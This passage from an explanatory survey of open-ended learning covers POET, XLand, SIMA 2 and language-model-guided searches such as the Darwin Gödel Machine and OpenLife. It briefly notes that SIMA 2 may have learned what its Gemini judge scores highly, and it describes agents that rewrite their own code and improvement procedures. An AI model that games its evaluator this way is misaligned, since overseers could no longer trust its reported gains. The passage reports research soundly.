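The score rises as the walker moves forward and drops by 100 points if it falls. An agent solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET keeps up to 20 courses active and retires the oldest to make room.

Transferring an agent to another course and back can unexpectedly improve it on the original course. In one run, the agent on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy on a new course with small stumps kept stumbling, but learned to stand up and jump over several hundred rounds of training. POET then copied this agent back to the flat course, where it developed a faster upright walk and reached 349 points. The crouching agent reached only 309 after the same amount of further training there.

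To test whether POET was necessary, its designers trained new agents directly on five hard courses it had created and solved, using the same training method. The best scores from five attempts at each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The agents had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because falling was penalized more than standing still.

The designers also tried a curriculum that started with flat ground and gradually raised the difficulty towards a target course. They called a course challenging if it had high stumps, wide gaps or very rough ground, very challenging if it had two of these, and extremely challenging if it had all three. Agents trained this way often solved the challenging courses but could not match POET's agents on the harder ones.

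The comparison somewhat favors POET. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, so it could not fail on them, and its designers concede that it cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The curriculum got as much computation as POET used to train the target's line of ancestors, but POET also used computation on all its other courses. A cleaner test was to run POET with transfer switched off. In three such runs, it solved no extremely challenging courses.

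Courses in the original POET could contain only a few types of obstacle, up to a maximum size. In *Enhanced POET*, small neural networks generate the terrain, and they can grow to produce ever more detailed landscapes. This required a new test of novelty. Wang and colleagues ranked all the agents by how well they did on each course, and counted a course as novel if its ranking differed from those of other courses. An agent that walks with one leg raised, for example, might come last on flat ground and first among high stumps.

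Wang and colleagues chose 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs of the enhanced version. Two standard training methods, used both directly and with a curriculum, could solve early courses but did far worse than POET on the middle and late ones. Wang and colleagues also counted how many new courses each version created and eventually solved. The original version's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, while the enhanced version's was still rising at 60,000, although a little more slowly after 30,000. They expect even this world to eventually run out of new terrain that the walker can physically cross.

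This count measures new problems solved, not complexity or intelligence. Wang and colleagues found that POET produced a collection of agents that tended to specialise in particular courses, instead of one agent that could do well anywhere.

### Hide-and-seek, XLand and Adaptive Agent

Opponents can also supply new challenges, because each improvement on one side makes the other side's problem harder. In an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, hiders learned to wall themselves in with movable boxes. Seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach. The players earned rewards for hiding or finding, not for using tools, but the designers had put the boxes and ramps in the world.

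Lehman and Stanley list several ways such arms races can stall. Both sides may settle for mediocre strategies, keep returning to earlier ones, or become so unequal that the weaker side has nothing to learn from.

DeepMind's XLand varied the games as well as the opponents. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) make each task from a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and the other players. Goals combine simple relations, such as being near, seeing or holding something, using "and", "or" and "not". In hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is "I see my opponent" and the hider's is "my opponent does not see me". Each game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player earns a point for every step at which its goal is true.

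Unlike POET, the XLand project aimed to train a single agent that could play every game. The program generated tasks to suit the agents' current abilities, and each generation of agents learned from the one before and played against it. Training on a fixed mix of tasks did not work.

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on games it had never played, including versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag. It scored on every test task that a person could solve. The tasks varied widely, but scoring is a low bar because an agent only has to meet its goal briefly. They describe its behaviour as generally useful rather than the best for any particular task. It often tried things out until it recognised that it had reached its goal. About 30 minutes of extra training on a new task could improve its performance greatly, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely.

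The successor, Adaptive Agent or AdA, had to work out new tasks while attempting them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes XLand 2.0, which adds rules governing what happens in a world and can hide some or all of them from the players. AdA could attempt each task several times. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory, so it could experiment in early attempts and use what it had learned in later ones.

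AdA comes closer to intelligence, in the sense of coping with unfamiliar tasks, because its training rewarded adapting quickly as well as performing well. Even so, its test worlds came from the same family as its training worlds, with new combinations of familiar kinds of goal, object and rule.

### The case for one increasingly general agent

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that open-ended learning is a promising route to general intelligence. They call agent A more general than agent B, relative to a set of tasks, if A performs acceptably on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task that B performs acceptably. An "increasingly general intelligence" is a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense.

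They argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of text or images will have blind spots wherever the collection has gaps, and will become outdated as the world changes. An agent in a simulator can explore only what the simulator can represent. Better models and training methods cannot supply the missing experience, so the system also needs a way to look for new data and tasks, preferably at the edge of its current abilities. In their view, the language models of 2022 were an attempt to reach generality without exploration.

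Jiang and colleagues conclude that an increasingly general intelligence arises if and only if the system explores in an open-ended way, and that it will eventually overtake any system that stops improving. The result depends heavily on what counts as a task. If reaching each spot in an endless maze counted as one, a robot that kept reaching new spots would become more general forever without learning to play chess. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by counting only tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from. That is reasonable, but the system then needs something besides exploration to steer it towards those tasks.

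Researchers still pursue this idea. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that agents trained on a steady supply of novel, learnable challenges generalise better to unseen tasks and new partners. But the most broadly capable systems since 2022 have been language models, trained first on large collections of text and then by reinforcement learning on tasks.

### Learning in generated worlds

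An agent can learn no more from a simulator than the simulator's designers built into it. Clune suggested replacing the simulator with a neural network that learns to predict what the world will look like after each action, and so could in principle represent any environment. Google DeepMind's Genie models work roughly like this. Google DeepMind (2024) showed an earlier agent, SIMA, following instructions in worlds that Genie 2 generated from a single picture. Genie 3 creates worlds from text or images and responds to a keyboard and mouse in real time.

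In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind trained an agent in worlds of this kind. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's large language model, that sees the screen and plays with a keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The team tested SIMA 2 on two games that it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with 2 for its predecessor. People who had never played succeeded in about 19% of first attempts at a sample of these tasks. The team warns against comparing the agent with people too closely, because people often failed by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring badly. Minecraft was also not entirely new to the agent, since Gemini already contained a good deal of information about the game. ASKA, a Viking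 survival game, was a fairer test because it came out only in 2024.

SIMA 2 then practised in ASKA without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model set tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the recordings and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trained on its scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its success rate rose from less than a quarter to 100%, and its average score passed that of experienced human players.

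The same Gemini judge scored both the training and these results, so part of the gain could come from learning what the judge scores highly. A test with a person giving the instructions is more convincing. After practising on tasks that Gemini chose, the agent followed the person's instructions through the game's sequence of inventions and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

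The team repeated the method in Genie 3, training in city scenes and testing in natural landscapes. The tasks mainly involved finding the way to an object, such as a lollipop in a shop or a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural-landscape tasks. The team calls this a preliminary first example of an agent learning inside such a general world model. According to Google DeepMind (2025), an agent's own experience can also help train its successor.

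Later work has concentrated on supplying more worlds and better training methods. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to generate environments for other agents to learn in. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) provides a large dataset for training agents to navigate and plan in varied scenes, followed by reinforcement learning inside a world model. The paper still describes general agents that can act across diverse open worlds as "largely unexplored", and attributes this to the lack of suitable data and a training recipe.

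### How much the designers supplied

The agents became more general over these years, but their designers also gave them more to start with.

| System | What the designers supplied | Where the abilities carried over |
|---|---|---|
| POET | The walker's body, the kinds of terrain and a reward for moving forward | Mostly to similar courses, since agents specialised |
| XLand | The physics, the objects and the relations that make up every goal | To unseen games with the same objects and relations |
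| Adaptive Agent | Much the same, plus rules that players may have to discover | To other tasks in XLand 2.0, after a few attempts |
| SIMA 2 | Human gameplay, and Gemini as the basis of the agent, its task setter and its judge | To new video games and generated worlds, on tasks such as navigation, gathering and using menus |

POET and XLand leave out most of what people find difficult. No POET obstacle course requires planning a week ahead, and no XLand goal involves the meaning of a sentence. Within those limits, the searches found skills that direct training could not, but they could not find skills that their worlds never rewarded.

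SIMA 2 escapes some of these limits because Gemini can describe and judge almost any task in words. It learned to do so from human writing, so its criteria for what is worth attempting came from people. Without gameplay training, Gemini rarely succeeded at the games. The smaller model on which SIMA 2 is based completed 3.2% of the test tasks in familiar games, and a larger one completed 7.0%.

The extra training also left SIMA 2 scoring about 8% lower than the model it came from on a test of programming, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. The team considers these losses modest. But by Jiang and colleagues' definition, SIMA 2 would probably not count as more general than the original model, because it gained new abilities but got worse at some old ones.

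## Search guided by language models

Gemini chose SIMA 2's practice tasks and scored its attempts. Earlier researchers had tried to do both with a formula. Since 2023, researchers have often replaced the formula with a model trained on human text or images, which brings human knowledge into the search. In some searches the model judges which candidates are worth keeping. In others it writes the changes that a search would otherwise make at random, or it controls the inhabitants of a simulated world.

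### Judging which tasks are interesting

A program that chooses an agent's training tasks can track learning progress, meaning how much the agent's success rate on each task has changed recently, and pick the tasks where it is changing fastest. This skips tasks the agent has mastered and tasks it cannot yet learn. But Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that it could also leave an agent rearranging silverware forever, because each new arrangement is something to learn. They argue that hand-written formulas for how interesting a task is all fail in some similar way, but that language models have already absorbed a sense of what people find interesting, because people write about it.

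They tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. They counted 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 1,023 extremely hard tasks and 90 boring ones, which only attached a number to an interesting task, as in "collect 7 wood". GPT-3 received a list of what the agent could already do well and labelled other tasks as interesting or boring. The program multiplied the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If all 105 easier tasks offered equal learning progress and GPT-3 labelled them all correctly, the agent would spend 99.4% of its practice on the 15 interesting ones, compared with 14% without the labels.

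Agents trained this way did better than agents that practised tasks at random or by learning progress alone. The Crafter test was easy for the model, though, because the experimenters had decided which tasks were interesting and made the boring ones by an obvious rule. GPT-3 could recognise dull repetitions but did not have to find interesting tasks that nobody had thought of.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) does not use a fixed list of tasks. A language model is given a few related tasks from an archive, then writes a new task and its environment as code. The model cannot read the whole archive at once, so a separate check compares the new task with the most similar old ones to judge whether it is interestingly different.

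### Judging simulated worlds

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet, to judge simulations such as Lenia, Particle Life and the Game of Life. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. Similar pictures get similar lists, as do a picture and a phrase that describes it. A search can therefore look for a simulation that matches a phrase, a set of simulations that look as different from one another as possible, or a simulation that keeps changing.

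To find a world that keeps changing, the program compares each picture from a run with all the earlier ones and calculates

score = average over T of [the highest similarity between picture T and any earlier picture],

where a lower score is better. If the closest earlier matches of three pictures have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. A frozen world scores about 1, and so does a long run of one that repeats a short cycle. Static would presumably score badly too, because one screen of static looks much like another to CLIP. In effect this is novelty search over the moments of one world's history, with CLIP deciding which differences count.

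The search found cellular automata that keep producing new patterns, as the Game of Life does, along with new Lenia creatures and flocking patterns. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method moves the subjective part of open-endedness into the model, which stands in for a human observer. Like the compression scores, CLIP's scores depend only on a recording of a world.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model that proposes each new target for this kind of search in Lenia, so that people don't have to.

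### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder, the website where people bred images, provides a test of whether a model can stand in for human observers. Each image came from a small neural network that computed a colour for every point. Users published thousands of images between 2008 and about 2016, and records of the ancestry of 9,758 of them survive.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the system and put vision-language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the users' place. In each session a model

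1. chose a published image to build on from a sample of 100, or started with random networks;
2. saw 15 candidate images and picked one or more as parents of the next 15;
3. repeated this for 20 generations;
4. published one image with a title.

Earle and colleagues did not tell the models what to make. At first the models could also choose when to publish, but they published almost immediately, so the researchers fixed the session length at slightly below the human average.

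Each run lasted 2,000 sessions. In the table, "common objects" measures how well the images cover 1,824 everyday things. The family tree is balanced when users build on many different images instead of a few favourites.

| Who chose | Common objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions | Balance of family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
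| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

With standard settings, the model's images were hardly more varied than those from random choices. It kept building on the same images and published dozens of near-copies, particularly of foxes and fishbones. People also made bigger changes from one image to the next. One human-made car descended from a face, an eye and a frog, while a similar car from the model descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

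Earle and colleagues tried several remedies. Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones increased variety but made the images less sharp. Letting the model see one earlier step reduced duplicates, but more memory mostly made the results worse. With ten steps of memory, several runs filled up with nearly photographic images of soda cans.

Giving the model different personalities worked best. With ten, each personality tended to stay in its own part of the archive, and one whose description mentioned the colour of terracotta clay published solid swatches of that colour. With 1,000, the captions became slightly more varied than those of the human images. But between 10% and 20% of the archive consisted of busy, mostly grey patterns that showed nothing recognisable and still received very varied captions. The search was again rewarding noise, even though a language model wrote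 the captions.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earle and colleagues say that boldness and discernment were missing, but they have not found out why. One of their guesses is that training models to be helpful on problems with checkable answers may make them less likely to do something on a whim. They did not combine the remedies, and they think longer runs would be worthwhile.

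### Writing the variations

Random changes to ordinary code usually break it. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) trained a small language model to output the program that trains its own offspring, so that errors in its output act as mutations. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies and 17 had mutations, all fatal. A large model trained on human code can make changes that are much more likely to work, so Hughes and colleagues recommended language models as a source of mutations.

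Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system of this kind. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

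1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new agents could view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

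Keeping an archive of earlier agents helped the search. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, much like the damaged organism in the lineage that evolved Avida's hardest function. When the experimenters kept only the latest working version, one bad change held back every later version. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon slowed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only because rewriting an agent is a programming task. Getting better at poetry would not make an agent better at changing its own code. The machine also follows a fixed procedure, written by people, for finding improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that procedure in the same editable program as the rest of the agent, so the system can rewrite it too.

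They tried this on tasks other than programming, including one where the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The typical score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a human-designed reviewing agent. The starting score is misleading because the first agent answered in the wrong format.

In another task, the agent had to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search selected agents whose rewards made the robot walk forward, and the final test was to write rewards that made it raise its body as high as possible. The evolved agents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the older system to the task by hand, its agents often wrote rewards that only made the robot stand tall. Over five runs, however, the difference between the two systems' scores was not statistically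 significant.

The best evidence that the system had become better at improving agents comes from a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original agent made little or no progress in 50 rounds. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced much better graders, and nearly all the benefit came from the part of the program that makes improvements, which had acquired a lasting memory and a way of tracking its results. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or accelerating improvement, because the underlying models, the tasks and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

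Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, applied a similar method to algorithms that learn how to search for the best solution to a numerical problem. They started with a naive template, and after a DeepSeek model had edited it for 100 rounds, the resulting algorithms beat the best human-made ones on three kinds of problem. The search appears to have selected algorithms using the same test problems as the final comparison, which probably inflated their results. Still, a copy of a known algorithm could at best have tied with the human-made ones.

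### Tasks and models that evolve together

All these systems work on tasks that people supplied. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, instead let tasks and models evolve together, as POET did with obstacle courses and walkers. They began with at least three versions of one language model, each trained for a different speciality. To make an offspring, the program finds how each of two parents differs from their common base model, adds a weighted mixture of those differences to the base, and slightly alters the result. This takes far less computation than training a new model.

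A larger language model writes the tasks, each with an answer and code that scores attempts. It makes a task harder, easier or just different, depending on how many of the current models can solve it. A separate check rejects tasks that resemble old ones, and the system replaces any task that no model can solve. The system favours models whose pattern of successes differs from that of better models.

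Dai and colleagues judged the result by coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. If one model correctly answers questions 1 and 2 on a four-question test, and another answers 2 and 3, each scores 50%, but their coverage is 75%. On standard tests that the search had not used, three evolved models from the Qwen 2.5 family covered 3.85% more than a single model with more than three times as many parameters as the trio.

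However, the group had three attempts at each question, while the large model had one. A fairer comparison is to ask the ordinary small model three times, and the evolved trio was then only 0.40% ahead. Across four model families, evolved trios beat this control by an average of 2.45%, with most of the advantage coming from one family. Coverage also assumes that someone can tell which answer is right. When it had to settle on one answer, the evolved Qwen 2 trio did 6.32% worse than the large model.

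### Language models as inhabitants

Language models can also control agents inside a simulated world instead of steering the world from outside. In *TerraLingua* (2026), 20 agents start on a grid where food is scarce. A language model chooses each agent's actions, such as moving, giving or stealing energy, and reproducing. Agents die when they run out of energy or after 100 steps, and offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits. Agents can leave written notes, which others can read, change or destroy even long after the author has died.

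The experimenters ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

| Version | Average survival of the population (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
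| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents whose prompt encouraged creativity wrote a great deal but rarely gathered food or reproduced, so their populations died out after about one lifetime. Populations with plentiful food also did badly, but this may be because they had longer memory, which also shortened survival when food was scarce.

In the standard version, the notes kept changing and building on one another. In one run, records of first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to rules for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. In another series, orders for everyone to report to a command post were answered by manifestos for independence, and then the orders returned. *TerraLingua* treats such notes as the only place where complexity can accumulate, because the models' weights never change. But the models had learned about protocols and manifestos from human writing,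 so they did not invent them from nothing.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the internet, rather than in a simulated world, for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a long-term memory, a file describing itself that it could rewrite, and a budget that paid for its computation. An agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

Over the weeks, a growing share of the agents' messages were not replies to anyone. Their independent work also became more distinct, although in conversation they still sounded alike. One wrote essays and a small game, and another composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

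The researchers caused part of this change. In late April they replaced instructions telling the agents that they had no independent goals with instructions telling them that they were artificial life. Unprompted activity rose steeply afterwards, and Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. The agents also ran on several different language models, which may have helped them diverge.

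No agent earned enough to survive on its starting balance, so from May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. The first outside income was $5 for a book of essays. Part of the difficulty was that websites use phone checks and CAPTCHAs to keep out non-human users. But Masumori and colleagues also found that models are much worse at finding the problems they need to solve to keep themselves going than at solving problems set for them as tasks.

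An agent's offspring or later versions do not inherit improved weights in either world. Hintze tried making the weights heritable in very small models, and the lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled.

### What the models already knew

Language models contain a great deal of knowledge before any of these searches begins, so the results cannot show that intelligence arises from growing complexity. None of the searches selected for complexity either. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, used test scores to choose which agents to develop further.

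The strongest agents of 2026 were instead made by training models to predict human data and then training them on tasks. Dai and colleagues complain that developers have to start each such run by hand, with fixed data or a fixed reward. This process needs neither a measure of complexity nor an open-ended search, so the success of language models is not evidence that a search for complexity would work, though it doesn't prove that one would fail.

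A more modest claim is that open-ended search can extend intelligence that something else created. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine also tested the original and evolved code with language models not used in the SWE-bench search, which gives a rough way to separate the search's contribution from the language model's.

| Language model | Original code | Evolved code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
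| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor gained nothing with the original code, but the evolved code added at least 30 points with either model. The search had therefore found improvements that also worked with other models. But the evolved code, which a language model had written, added only 10 points with o3-mini. The designers call the system "inherently limited" by the model underneath, and they leave it to future work to let the system retrain that model.

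Hughes and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, think a fixed collection of data is not enough. To go beyond it, a system has to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do. They argue that records of past discoveries are a poor substitute because people seldom write down the whole process. They see language models and open-ended search as complementary, since the search finds new knowledge and the model directs the search towards things that matter to people. In 2024 they also expected the gains from training larger models on passive data to level off soon. That is hard to check, because developers have since added so much training on tasks. The new optimisation algorithms support the idea that search can take a model beyond what people had already made, at least where a computer can score the results.

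Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to using human taste as the guide. A judge like OMNI's in effect selects tasks that a person would want to learn next, but a machine learns differently and starts with different knowledge, so it may learn nothing from those tasks. They add that a language model has no special ability to predict what it could still learn, and that it may not be able to identify promising directions in fields no person has explored. They prefer compression progress, which depends on the learner.

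OMNI partly avoids this objection, because it measures learning progress on the agent itself and uses human taste only to choose among tasks the agent is learning. But it filters tasks so strictly that an agent would almost never train on collecting exactly seven pieces of wood, even if doing so happened to teach it something general about quantities. How much this matters depends on the aim. A designer who wants a machine to make things people value has good reason to use human taste, although the Picbreeder experiment suggests that today's models imitate it imperfectly. Someone who hopes a machine will reach general intelligence by its own route has much less reason to assume that people would recognise the useful steps.
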